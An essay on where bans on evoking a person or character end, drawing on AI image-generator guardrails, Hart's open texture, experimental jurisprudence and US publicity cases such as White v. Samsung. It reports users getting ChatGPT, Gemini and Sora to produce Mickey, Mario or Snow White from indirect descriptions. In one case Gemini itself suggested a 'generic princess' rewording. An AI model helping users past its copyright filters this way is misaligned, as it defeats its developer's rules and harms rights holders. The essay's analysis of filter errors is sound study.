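# Where a prohibited concept ends when it can be evoked indirectly

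## Naming something and bringing it to mind

Many rules forbid people to use a particular person, character or product without permission. An advertiser may not put an actor's face on a coffee tin without the actor's consent, and a company whose AI makes pictures from written requests may bar it from drawing another company's cartoon characters. These rules are easy to apply when somebody uses the name or copies the face, but hard to apply when somebody leaves out the name and describes the thing so well that everyone thinks of it anyway. Courts have dealt with this problem for decades in disputes over advertisements, product names and cartoons. Companies that build AI models now face it whenever they tell a model what it must not produce.

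In 2023, the technology journalist Harry McCracken asked ChatGPT for a picture of Mickey Mouse. ChatGPT refused, with a message that it could not create images of copyrighted characters. McCracken then described a cartoon mouse from the 1930s with round black ears, no whiskers, and red overalls with white buttons, and ChatGPT produced a picture. Boing Boing (2023) presented the exchange as a trick for getting DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to draw Mickey by describing him without naming him.

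### Three acts that a ban may cover

McCracken's first request named Mickey Mouse, and the picture produced after the second request depicted him. The description in between contained neither his name nor his image, yet most people who know the character would think of Mickey when reading it. This is an example of evocation, which means bringing something to an audience's mind, with or without naming or depicting it.

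Naming, depicting and evoking usually go together, so people who write rules often fail to separate them, but each can happen alone. A newspaper report on a copyright lawsuit can name a character without showing it. A good portrait of an obscure person depicts that person without bringing anyone to a stranger's mind. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 can generate copyrighted motifs without explicit prompt* describes a case of evoking with hardly any depicting. A user on X asked ChatGPT for video game concept art of a plumber exploring mysterious pipes full of treasure. Apart from a red cap, little in the result pointed to Mario, the plumber in Nintendo's games. The user then asked for the character to look into the camera, and the next picture was a perfect copy of Mario. A ban on depicting Mario would cover only the second picture, but a ban on evoking him might well cover the first too, because a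 plumber, pipes, treasure and a red cap together are enough to remind anyone who has played the games of him.

A restricted concept is a person, character, product or subject that a rule forbids someone to depict, use or bring to mind. In this case, it is Mario. A cue is a feature that makes an audience more likely to think of the concept, such as the red cap. A cue can be a word, a costume, a setting, a voice or a shape, and a single cue may be innocent, since plenty of people wear red caps. The audience is the people whose recognition or confusion determines whether someone has broken the rule.

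Naming, depicting and evoking a character require different kinds of evidence. Searching a text shows whether it names Mickey Mouse. Deciding whether a picture depicts him requires comparing it with another picture of him, and people can disagree about how similar the two must be. Whether a picture evokes him depends on what it brings to mind for its audience, so someone has to ask them or guess what they would answer.

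### Rules about features and rules about results

A list rule forbids specified features, such as a name, a face or a voice, as in "do not print the words Mickey Mouse". An effect rule, such as "do not make people think of Mickey Mouse", forbids producing a particular result in the audience's mind by any means.

Image generators' protections include both kinds of rule. Developers disclose few details, but *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) says these protections may range from blocklists, which stop requests containing a forbidden name, to classifiers, which are models that inspect the finished picture before the user receives it. A blocklist is a pure list rule, while a classifier that looks for recognisable characters is closer to an effect rule, with a machine used in place of the audience.

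A list rule is useful because people can tell in advance whether they are about to break it, but it misses anything left off the list. Adding ordinary words is a poor repair because they have other uses. "Apple", for example, names both a technology company and a fruit. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports generating Mario from the two words "videogame, plumber", but a list that banned "plumber" would hinder anyone who wanted a picture of a plumber.

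An effect rule has no such gaps, at least in theory. If a drawing makes the audience think of Mickey, it doesn't matter whether the ears or the buttons reminded them of him. But the rule leaves illustrators uncertain, because they have to predict what strangers will think of when they see a drawing, and two careful people can make different predictions.

### Misses and overblocking

Any boundary can fail in two ways. A miss is a case the rule should catch but does not. The picture McCracken obtained is a miss if OpenAI aimed to keep Mickey Mouse out of ChatGPT's pictures altogether. Overblocking is forbidding or refusing a case that should be allowed.

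Google's image tools offer a possible example of overblocking. In December 2025 Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter which complained, among other things, that Google had no adequate technology to prevent infringement. Two months later, according to ARY News' *Google blocks Disney-related prompts on Gemini and Nano Banana tools* (2026), the news site CNET asked for a happy cartoon mouse with a black ball nose, big yellow shoes, and red shorts with two white buttons. Google's tool refused, citing "concerns from third-party content providers". This was an indirect prompt, one that describes a concept, or uses words associated with it, without naming it. The earliest versions of Mickey Mouse are now in the public domain, so a filter that refuses everything resembling Mickey also blocks images that copyright no longer stops anyone from drawing.

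One system can make both errors in the same period. Haughton's *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise* reports that Google's chatbot Gemini refused requests for Elsa, Bambi and Darth Vader but readily drew Mickey Mouse, Minnie Mouse and Donald Duck in Disney's parks when asked for them by name. Anecdotes like these are limited evidence, because the same request can get different answers on different tries. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* reports that ChatGPT answered some requests for pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli with copyright warnings but produced the pictures for others.

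Either error is easy to eliminate alone. A generator with no filter never overblocks. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) points out that a generator that answered every request with random noise would never infringe a copyright but would be useless. Keeping both errors low is harder, so He and colleagues score a protected system on whether a copyrighted character appears in the output and on whether the output still shows what the user asked for. A request for a cartoon mouse should still produce a cartoon mouse, but not a copyrighted one.

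Reducing one error tends to increase the other because the restricted concept shares cues with permitted concepts that resemble it. If a developer blocks every request for a cartoon mouse, the filter will stop almost every description of Mickey, but also a parent's request for a mouse in a party hat on a birthday invitation. If the developer instead blocks only requests that mention a cartoon mouse, round black ears, red clothing and white buttons together, the parent's request will get through, but so will CNET's description, which doesn't mention ears. McCracken's description and CNET's share only the mouse, the red clothing and the white buttons, so a list of cues based on one could easily fail on the other. Requiring fewer cues blocks more descriptions of Mickey, but also more requests for permitted mice.

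This trade-off holds for a given test using given information, but better information can reduce both errors at once. The request for a plumber among pipes could produce a picture of Mario or of a stranger, and only a check on the finished picture can tell which. That check takes computing time and makes some mistakes of its own.

The two errors, misses and overblocking, also differ in how likely they are to draw complaints. A film studio that finds its character in an AI picture has a reason to complain and lawyers to do it. A person whose request for a birthday mouse is blocked will usually reword it or give up. A developer who listens only to complaints will therefore probably hear more about misses and gradually block too much.

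### Four choices behind every boundary

Anyone who draws this kind of boundary decides, often without noticing, what effect on which audience counts, how strong it must be, and which purposes excuse it.

A picture of a plumber in a red cap may only remind viewers of Mario, or it may lead them to think that the figure is Mario or that Nintendo made or approved the picture. A parodist needs people to be reminded of Mario but doesn't want them to think Nintendo was involved, so a rule against reminding people would prohibit parody, while a rule against false belief would allow it. OpenAI made a similar choice about style. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the company said that it prevents pictures in the style of individual living artists but permits broader studio styles, so a picture may still remind people of a studio's films.

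Recognition also depends on who is looking. TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is threatening legal action against AI companies* reports that in November 2026 Axel Scheffler, who drew the Gruffalo, the monster of a well-known British picture book, said he was "seriously considering" legal action over AI pictures that put the creature in places such as Oktoberfest. Parents of small children in Britain would recognise the Gruffalo at once, but many adults elsewhere would see only a furry monster. A rule therefore has to specify whether it means recognition by the general public, by the people who buy such books or by the character's admirers. When a developer uses a model as the judge, the result depends on what that model can recognise. Hoag and colleagues, who used one to look for characters, celebrities and logos, warn that such a judge is likely to recognise famous ones more reliably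 than obscure ones.

A rule against evoking a concept must specify how many members of the audience have to think of it and how definitely each has to do so. Nearly any cartoon mouse will make somebody think of Mickey for a moment, so a rule that counted every such thought would forbid cartoon mice. In their written instructions, Hoag and colleagues told their judge to count any depiction, including a partial, stylised or altered one, but to answer no if the picture was too generic to settle on a single name. These instructions require one definite name, but they don't specify whether to count a picture that six viewers in ten would give the same name.

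The remaining choice is whether the purpose of an evocation matters. In December 2025, just after Disney had agreed to license characters to OpenAI, a columnist asked OpenAI's tools to show Snow White in a way unsuitable for young children, and they declined. MediaPost's *Snow White And The Seven Prompts* reports that Gemini also refused, but then suggested asking for a satirical cartoon of a tired, "generic fairytale princess" in a tattered blue and yellow peasant dress, rudely shooing woodland creatures away, with a red "SOLD" sign on the castle behind her. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, accepted that request. Despite the word "generic", the details all point to Snow White, and the joke fails for a viewer who does not think of her. A strict ban on evocation would forbid the picture, while a ban with an exception for satire would allow it, even if the request used her name. Permission can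 change the outcome in a similar way, since a picture that breaks the rule on one service may be lawful on another whose owner has paid for a licence.

### The interests that the law protects

Four bodies of law have had to make these choices. The right of publicity, mostly a matter of state law in the United States, protects a person's interest in controlling how others use his or her identity, usually for commercial gain. Trademark law protects buyers' ability to tell whose goods they are buying, and with it the reputation a seller has earned under a name or sign. The law on protected geographical names, especially developed in the European Union, protects the producers of a regional speciality such as champagne against others who trade on its reputation. Copyright in characters protects the original expression that makes up an author's character from being copied without permission.

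The interest a rule protects largely determines which effects should count. If the harm is a mistaken purchase, a shopper who is reminded of a famous brand but knows the product is something else has not been harmed. If the harm is that a stranger profits from a reputation others built, the reminder may itself be the harm, even when the shopper is not confused. Even when the interest is well chosen, there will be cases that the rule's wording does not settle. Philosophers call this property of language open texture.

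### How models connect words with pictures and rules

Image generators learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, many of them from the web. In a diffusion model, a common design, the training program adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to remove the noise using the caption as a guide. A text encoder first turns the caption into lists of numbers, and words with related uses tend to get similar numbers. After training, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture that fits the user's request.

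If "Mario" and "plumber" both keep appearing beside pictures of the same man in a red cap, both words can make a model more likely to produce him, even if nobody has told it that one is a name and the other a trade. According to a hypothesis from He and colleagues, models come to associate a character with the words people commonly use around it, until seemingly generic words act as triggers. The researchers also note that a character, unlike a single stored picture, behaves like a general concept that can appear in many poses and sizes, so a search for exact copies of training pictures will miss most of its appearances.

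A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns from text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on people's judgements of its answers, until it usually follows the instructions it is given. A developer can therefore write a rule in ordinary sentences and place it before the user's message. The model processes the rule and the request together as one text, and both affect how likely each possible next word is. It does not check the request against the rule the way a program checks a password.

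OpenAI combined the two kinds of model in DALL·E 3. A language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. It follows written policies that include avoiding copyrighted content. Such policies can be worded very loosely. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* tests an instruction to be creative and not to infringe any copyright. The instruction doesn't specify which effect to avoid, in which audience, how strong the effect must be, or what would excuse it, so the model has to fill these in.

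## Why no definition settles every case

A developer who finds an instruction like "do not infringe any copyright" too loose will probably try to define its terms. Careful definitions remove a lot of doubt, but the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that they can never remove all of it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later used Waismann's idea to explain why courts keep facing cases that the wording of a statute does not settle. Their account fits many disputes over prohibited things, but it fits evocation less well, because a picture can bring Mickey Mouse to mind without being a borderline case of Mickey Mouse.

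### Waismann's gold

According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), Waismann first presented open texture in his paper "Verifiability". He was arguing against verificationism, the view that a statement about the world has meaning only if observation could conclusively verify it. One of his examples was gold, which chemists can define with apparent precision, for instance by the lines in its spectrum. Waismann asked what they should say about a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, but gave off a new kind of radiation. The definition doesn't settle the question, because the people who wrote it had never imagined such a substance. They could add a clause about radiation, but they could later meet another surprise that the longer definition didn't cover. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, traces the problem to our inability to foresee every situation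 in which we might have to apply a term.

Open texture differs from vagueness. People already disagree about how to apply vague words such as "heap" or "pink" in everyday use, for example over whether a salmon-coloured wall is pink. A more exact rule can settle this, as when a paint company decides which shades it will sell as pink. "Gold" is not vague in this way, since chemists agree about the samples they have examined, but it is open-textured because they could still find a sample they disagree about. An ambiguous word has two or more separate meanings, as "mouse" means both an animal and a computer accessory, and the surrounding words usually show which one is meant. A ban on drawing mice may be ambiguous until the context rules out the accessory. It may then still be vague about how mouse-like a cartoon animal must be to count, and open-textured about things nobody has drawn yet.

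Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises that description, along with his apparent assumption that only definitions draw boundaries. People also learn where a word stops applying from examples and from other speakers' corrections. This is a fair objection to Waismann's picture of language, but it doesn't solve the problem for anyone who has to write a rule, because a set of examples can fail to settle a new case as easily as a definition can.

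### Hart's park

The best-known illustration of this idea comes from Hart (1958), who imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. The US Congressional Research Service (2018) later added pushchairs, golf carts, drones and an ambulance on its way to an injured visitor.

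Hart called the settled cases the core of a word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. In the core, a park keeper who knows English can apply the rule without asking whether the result is good. In the penumbra, the words don't settle the case, so a judge has to choose by considering aims and values. The core mattered to Hart because he was defending legal positivism, the view that law and morality are conceptually separate. If officials can turn away a car just by reading the rule, they can sometimes tell what the law is without moral reasoning.

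In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart borrowed Waismann's term "open texture" and explained why legislators cannot eliminate borderline cases. They can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't fully settled what they want. People who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet are thinking of cars and buses. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, someone has to decide for the first time how much quiet to give up for the child's pleasure, and a definition of "vehicle" can't settle that.

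A real case of this kind had reached the US Supreme Court in 1931. In *McBoyle v. United States*, prosecutors had used a law against moving stolen motor vehicles between states to convict a man over a stolen aeroplane. The law defined motor vehicles as cars, trucks, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails. An aeroplane propels itself and doesn't run on rails, but the definition didn't settle whether it was a vehicle, because it relied on that word without explaining it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the law should not cover aeroplanes, because its words would "evoke in the common mind" only things that move on land.

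### Fuller's truck

Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, challenged the easy cases in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). He supposed that some local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park, and that other residents thought the memorial ugly and invoked the rule against vehicles. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet Fuller did not think the rule clearly kept it out. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller was denying that language alone fixes a core, and would have had little quarrel with the penumbra.

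Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station, under which the police arrest two men. One is a passenger waiting for a late train at three in the morning, sitting upright and snoring gently. The other has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down on a bench, but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger is asleep, though the other man's behavior is obviously much closer to the conduct the rule is meant to prevent.

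Much later, in the introduction to *Essays in Jurisprudence and Philosophy* (1983), Hart conceded that the conventions of language do not by themselves decide whether a rule applies, because a rule's obvious or agreed purpose can also help to determine its content. This did not commit him to bringing morality into every case, because a judge can recognise a rule's agreed purpose while thinking that purpose foolish. For Fuller, finding the purpose meant working out what good the rule ought to serve, which is already a moral question.

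Either version requires somebody to identify the purpose, which can be as hard as interpreting the words. *Purposes in Law and in Life* reports four experiments in which laypeople and lawyers did not equate a law's purpose with its makers' original intentions or with the morally good ends it could pursue. A ban on drawing Mickey Mouse might exist to protect Disney's income, to stop parents from being misled about who made a toy, or to keep Mickey out of obscene pictures. A cheap lunchbox with his face on it and small print saying "not a Disney product" defeats the first purpose, may not defeat the second, and has nothing to do with the third.

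### Precise rules, broad standards and fair notice

People who write prohibitions can choose how much to decide in advance. Lawyers contrast a rule in the narrow sense, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, with a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A good speed limit takes some effort to set, but a police officer can apply it in seconds. The standard is quick to write, but drivers, officers and judges must then work out what speed is reasonable on a wet night near a school.

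Precise rules match their purposes poorly in edge cases. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, illustrate this with a man who bans shoes from his flat to keep the floor clean. His ban is overinclusive when it stops a guest from trying on a brand-new pair, and underinclusive when it lets in a guest with muddy bare feet. In content-filter terms, banning the new shoes is overblocking and allowing the muddy feet is a miss. Schauer nevertheless argues for following the text in many such cases, because doing so is faster and takes fewer resources, and because officials who look for the best result every time will often make more mistakes than officials who just read the rule.

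List rules tend to be precise and effect rules broad, with exceptions. "Do not copy her distinctive manner" is a list rule, but it describes the feature very loosely. "Do not publish a drawing that more than a quarter of surveyed adults name as Mickey Mouse" forbids an effect with an exact limit, though an illustrator would need a survey to find out whether a sketch exceeded it.

Under the vagueness doctrine in American constitutional law, courts can strike down a law if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it lets the police enforce it as they please. Courts are strictest with criminal laws and laws that restrict speech. Holmes made a related point in the aeroplane case, writing that the law should give fair warning in language that ordinary people understand.

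*Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971) dealt with a problem similar to evocation. Cincinnati had made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and behave in a way that annoyed passers-by. The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down, remarking that conduct which annoys some people does not annoy others. Guilt depended on the reactions of strangers, and the city had not specified which strangers or how annoyed they had to be. A criminal ban on reminding people of something would be open to the same objection unless it specified an audience and a threshold. The ruling does not bind a private company that writes rules for its own AI model, but the company's users have much the same need to know which requests the model will refuse.

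It is unclear how much notice a precise text gives. Cross (2023), in *The Fair Notice Fiction*, argues that notifying the public through the words of statutes has always been a fiction, and *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* uses survey evidence to challenge the claim that reading statutes by their text promotes fair notice. Hardly anyone reads a statute before going to the park, but an advertising agency with lawyers does read the law before it hires an actor's double, so the argument for exact wording is stronger in the agency's case.

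### How people apply a rule's words

Hart's core exists only if people broadly agree about what ordinary words cover. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, tested this with the word "vehicle". In one of his four experiments, 96 US judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public considered 25 things, from a bus to a pair of crutches. Some participants judged whether each thing was a vehicle. The rest judged whether it was an "ailac", a word Tobia invented so that they couldn't rely on what they knew about vehicles. Some of them were given only a dictionary definition of "vehicle", which began "a means of carrying or transporting something". The others were given a list of words that often appear near "vehicle" in news articles, with some sample sentences.

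All the judges counted a bus as a vehicle when they relied on their own understanding, but they split about evenly over a canoe, as did the students and the public. This is good evidence that the word has a core of clear cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones, and that legal training does little to shrink the penumbra. The dictionary and the news data misled people in different directions. Most judges who used the dictionary accepted a baby carrier worn on the shoulder as a vehicle, while about 81 per cent of those who used the news data denied that an aeroplane was one. Tobia calculates that someone who relied on either source alone would typically go wrong in 20 to 35 per cent of cases, although the figure changes with the share of people who must agree before a use counts as ordinary.

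Each group of judges had only about thirty members. But Tobia also ran a larger experiment, with 2,835 people and ten words including "weapon", "food" and "labor", and the methods again gave widely different answers. Martinez, in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, has since compared how AI models, lawyers and non-lawyers read legal texts.

A smaller experiment suggests why the news data went wrong. Tobia asked 82 people to rate how far each of ten things was a prototypical vehicle, and how far it was technically one. The verdicts of people who had used the news data had a correlation of 0.93 with the prototypical ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the dictionary verdicts had a correlation of 0.95 with the technical ratings. News articles mostly mention typical vehicles, just as people asked to name a pet say "dog" more often than "kangaroo". Holmes reached a narrow meaning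 in the aeroplane case in a similar way, by reading the word according to the typical things it brought to mind.

These participants judged a word with no purpose attached. Struchiner and colleagues supplied both text and purpose in a study of 200 volunteers, who read about rules on shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. The estimated chance that a participant would call an act a violation was 93 per cent when it violated both the text and the purpose of a rule, 62 per cent when it was harmless and broke only the text, 22 per cent when it was harmful but the text didn't cover it, and 4 per cent when it violated neither. Text therefore counted for more than purpose, as Hart would have hoped, though purpose clearly counted too. The exception was Hart's own example of vehicles in a park, where the harmless act involved a toy car, which most people did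 not consider a vehicle.

The preference for text depended on whether the researchers also asked about blame. In a further study, 364 people used a seven-point scale to rate whether someone had broken a rule. Those who also rated whether the person deserved blame gave harmless breaches of the text an average of 4.58 and harmful acts outside the text 3.45. Without the question about blame, the averages were 3.46 and 3.54, which is no real difference. Many people apparently express disapproval through their answer about the rule unless they can express it separately. Another study, of 175 people and 24 less clear-cut cases, supports this. One case concerned a driver who dictated text messages and caused an accident, under a law against texting while driving. Across the cases, verdicts on the rule correlated about as strongly with other participants' judgements of blame (0.61) as with their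 judgements of whether the act fitted the text (0.55).

Later work has mostly confirmed that both the text of a rule and its purpose influence people's judgments. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) reports studies with 5,794 participants in all. It found a widespread tendency to follow the letter of a rule over its spirit at 15 sites in different cultures, though the strength of the tendency varied markedly. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set their moral views aside. In a two-player game, people who had to reach the same answer without communicating kept closer to the literal meaning. The paper suggests that the literal meaning gives people with different values something to agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) lists further studies, including one with children,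 in which both text and purpose had an influence. It also reports that morally good purposes have more influence when people answer under time pressure.

In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, participants see pairs of possible vehicles. Some choose the better example of a vehicle, while others choose the worse violation of the rule against vehicles in the park. Separating the questions is sensible because a moped may be a poorer example of a vehicle than a parked van but still do more to spoil a quiet park.

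### Borderline cases and evocations

Another study by Struchiner and colleagues comes close to addressing the difference between being a thing and calling it to mind. They told 272 volunteers about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after a customer's dog ran around, jumped and barked. Each volunteer then considered four of eight possible violations and rated, among other things, how much the animal or object looked like a dog.

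| What the customer brought | Said the rule was broken | Looked like a dog (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly behaved dog in a realistic pig costume | 98% | 2.7 |
| Badly behaved dog | 96% | 6.3 |
| Quiet dog, easily mistaken for a toy | 90% | 4.7 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.6 |
| Stuffed (taxidermied) dog | 44% | 6.0 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 5.7 |
| Cat | 23% | 2.0 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.4 |

Looking like a dog had no detectable effect on the verdicts. A robot dog would make almost any diner think of dogs, but only about a quarter of the volunteers thought it broke the rule, while nearly all thought the dog that looked like a pig did. They took "no dogs" to be about dogs, not reminders of dogs. The study used a single rule and recruited its volunteers through social media, so it is modest evidence about people in general. It also didn't test how they would apply a ban on reminders.

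Hart's puzzle about the canoe is whether it counts as a "vehicle". A ban on evocation depends instead on whether one thing makes an audience think of another, and the two tests can give very different results. For example, Tobia's list of words that often appear near "vehicle" includes "traffic", "fuel", "parking" and "seat". Any of these might make someone think of a car, but none is a borderline vehicle. A canoe may well be a vehicle, though hardly anyone who sees one on a lake thinks of vehicles.

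Making the definition sharper therefore does little to limit a ban on evocation. Abraham Lincoln is about as sharply defined as a restricted concept can be, since there was only one President Lincoln and there are no borderline cases. Suppose a rule forbids advertisers to bring him to mind. A tall black hat might do it, and so might a log cabin, a beard without a moustache, a box at a theatre or the words "four score". These are plainly not Lincoln, so they aren't in the penumbra of his name. The problem also doesn't depend on surprises like Waismann's strange gold, because hats and cabins are ordinary things that anyone might put in an advertisement today. The list can also grow without any change in who Lincoln was. If a popular film gave him a yellow umbrella, yellow umbrellas would start to evoke him.

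A defender of Hart could reply that "things that evoke Lincoln" is also a concept with a core and a penumbra. A portrait from the five-dollar note would be in the core and a log cabin perhaps in the penumbra. This is logically right, and the words "bring to mind" do have open texture. For example, it is unclear whether a picture brings Lincoln to mind if a viewer thinks of him only after someone asks which president it resembles. But Hart's core was useful because people could apply the rule to clear cases just by understanding its words. A park keeper who understands "vehicle" can turn away a bus, whereas someone who understands "Lincoln" and "evoke" still can't tell whether a log cabin breaks the rule without knowing what the audience associates with log cabins.

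Past decisions also help less. Once a court has decided that a moped is a vehicle, people can make a good guess about a motor scooter. A decision that the hat evokes Lincoln gives them little help with the cabin, because the hat and the cabin share only their connection with him.

Defining Lincoln doesn't settle where the rule ends, so the rule-writer has to set the limit by choosing an audience and a threshold, or by using the rule's purpose, as Fuller would. If the rule exists to stop people from believing that a president's family endorses a bank, it doesn't cover a log cabin on a syrup tin, no matter how many shoppers think of Lincoln when they see it.

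## How minor cues combine to identify a person

A tall black hat or a theatre box may not evoke Abraham Lincoln alone, but most Americans who saw both would think of him. American judges saw the same effect in advertisements for cigarettes, cars and video recorders, where advertisers left out a celebrity's name and face but kept enough details for the audience to recognise the person. The celebrities sued under the right of publicity, and the courts had to decide whether details that anyone may use separately can together amount to using a person's identity.

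### From a racing car to an imitated voice

Lothar Motschenbacher, a professional racing driver, decorated his cars so that fans could tell them from other drivers' cars. They were solid red with a narrow white pinstripe, and his number, 11, was on a white oval instead of the usual circle. In 1970 the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds and its advertising agency used a stock photograph with his car in the foreground to make a television commercial for Winston cigarettes. They changed the number to 71, added a spoiler with the word "Winston" on it, and gave the driver a speech balloon praising the cigarettes, but they kept the red paint, the pinstripe and the oval.

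In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (1974), a Winston cigarette advertisement showed a racing driver's car with its number changed. The driver's face was not visible, and the trial judge ruled that he was anonymous. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, disagreed. Its judges accepted that nobody could recognise Motschenbacher's features, but the decorations appeared only on his cars, and several viewers had recognised the car and inferred that Winston sponsored it. The changed number made him harder to identify but did not rule it out. The judges contrasted an earlier case, in which a magazine had printed a photograph of another driver's overturned car. That photograph showed mostly the underside, with no number or markings and nobody visible inside, so readers had nothing to connect with him.

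In *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983), the cue was a catchphrase. The announcer of *The Tonight Show* introduced its host, Johnny Carson, with the words "Here's Johnny", and a Michigan company sold portable toilets under that name. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled that the company had taken Carson's identity even without using his "name or likeness". The court added that the company could have called its product the John William Carson Portable Toilet without breaking the rule, because using Carson's full real name would not have exploited his identity as a celebrity. A list rule that banned his full name would therefore have blocked the harmless label and allowed the one that made people think of him.

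In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the cue was a voice. Ford's advertising agency told a singer to sound as much like Bette Midler as possible in a commercial that used a song Midler had made famous. Several people told Midler they thought she had recorded it. A California statute protected a person's voice and likeness, but the Ninth Circuit held that it didn't apply, because the singer had used her own voice and "likeness" covered only visual images. The court still allowed Midler to go to trial under the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case.

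Motschenbacher was in the photograph, and listeners thought Midler was in the commercial, although she was not. Carson's case went a little further, since nobody would have thought that he was present himself, though a customer might suppose that he had agreed to the joke. In all three cases, the audience could believe that the celebrity was connected with the product, and the identifying details were closely associated with one person.

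### The robot on the game-show set

Vanna White turned the letters on *Wheel of Fortune*, a television game show with an estimated forty million daily viewers. Samsung and its advertising agency ran a series of humorous magazine advertisements that showed Samsung's products still in use in the twenty-first century. One showed a raw steak that future scientists had found to be healthy. Another showed a robot in a blond wig, a long gown and large jewellery, turning a letter on what looked like the *Wheel of Fortune* set, above the caption "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Samsung had paid the other celebrities in the series, but it did not pay White or get her consent.

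In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), White sued under both a California statute and the state's common law. The statute made it unlawful to knowingly use another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in advertising without consent. All three Ninth Circuit judges rejected her statutory claim because the robot in Samsung's advertisement had mechanical features, whereas a shop dummy moulded to White's own face might have been a likeness. They did not decide when a caricature becomes a likeness.

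The judges split over the common-law claim. The trial judge had dismissed that claim too, because the court in an earlier case, brought by Clint Eastwood, had described the wrong as taking a person's "name or likeness". Judge Alfred Goodwin, writing for the majority, replied that Eastwood had sued over his name and photographs, so the California judges had no reason to consider anything else. The phrase came from a 1960 article in which the legal scholar William Prosser summarised the lawsuits he had found so far. Prosser added in a footnote that somebody might take a person's identity by impersonation, without using the name or likeness, though no such case seemed to have arisen. By 1992 there had been at least three, and Goodwin saw no reason to limit the right to the kinds of case Prosser had summarised.

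The majority treated an advertiser's method only as evidence of whether he had taken someone's identity. A rule that covered only nine methods, Goodwin wrote, "merely challenges the clever advertising strategist to come up with the tenth". He thought such a rule would hurt the most famous people most, because an advertiser can evoke them most easily without a name, face or voice.

Goodwin then asked readers to imagine a television commercial with another robot, shown during professional basketball games. The robot is bald, has an African-American complexion, and wears black Air Jordan shoes and a red basketball uniform with black trim and the number 23, but no player's or team's name. It dunks a ball one-handed with its legs apart and its tongue out. Each detail reveals little by itself, but from all of them together, anyone who had followed the sport would know that the commercial was about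 Michael Jordan.

The majority applied the same reasoning to Samsung's robot. Many women have blond hair and wear long gowns and large jewellery, and a few of them might turn letters while playing Scrabble, but only White did so on the set of *Wheel of Fortune*. The advertisers had also called the picture the "Vanna White" ad. Jordan is an easier case than White because the shoes are sold under his name and sticking out his tongue was a personal habit, while most of the cues that identified White came from her job.

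The majority held that a jury should decide whether Samsung was liable. It also sent White's trademark claim to trial, where the question was whether readers would think she endorsed the product. In 1994 a jury awarded her $403,000.

Judge Arthur Alarcon, who dissented on the common-law claim, conceded that "anyone seeing the commercial advertisement would be reminded of Vanna White", but he thought that was not enough. In the earlier cases, the car, the phrase and the voice were the only information about who the person was, and nothing dispelled the impression that the celebrity had taken part. Readers of Samsung's advertisement could see a metal robot. He thought the majority had confused White with the role of hostess that the robot was playing, and wrote that on their view Gene Autry could have sued every other singing cowboy.

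Alarcon also relied on the fact that California's legislature added voice and signature to its statute in 1984 but did not add identity. This is a reasonable objection to judges extending the list themselves, but it is weaker because the statute expressly left people free to use any other remedies the law provided, as the Ninth Circuit had already noted in Motschenbacher's case.

### Removing the game board

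In 1993, the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* Judge Alex Kozinski, joined by two colleagues, dissented. He said the original ruling made it unlawful for advertisers simply to remind the public of a celebrity.

Kozinski considered the advertisement's cues separately. He guessed that at least ten million blond women wore dresses and jewellery like White's. Without the game board, he wrote, "no one would think of Vanna White", but readers would still think of her if the advertiser kept the board and replaced the robot with a brunette, a man in women's clothes or a monkey in a wig and gown. He concluded that the set evoked her. Because White did not own the set and was connected with it only through her job, he argued, the ruling gave her an exclusive right in "what she does for a living".

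The same reasoning would apply to anybody with a famous role. An astronaut stepping onto the moon would remind people of Neil Armstrong, and a masked man on a horse would remind older viewers of Clayton Moore, who played the Lone Ranger. If a person owns anything that reminds people of her, the first performer to become famous in a job has a claim against pictures of other people doing it. Kozinski expected employers to hesitate before hiring a newcomer whose manner resembled an established star's. He counted 54 news stories about the actor Christian Slater, 26 of which discussed his supposed resemblance to Jack Nicholson, and asked whether Nicholson could sue if Slater appeared in a commercial.

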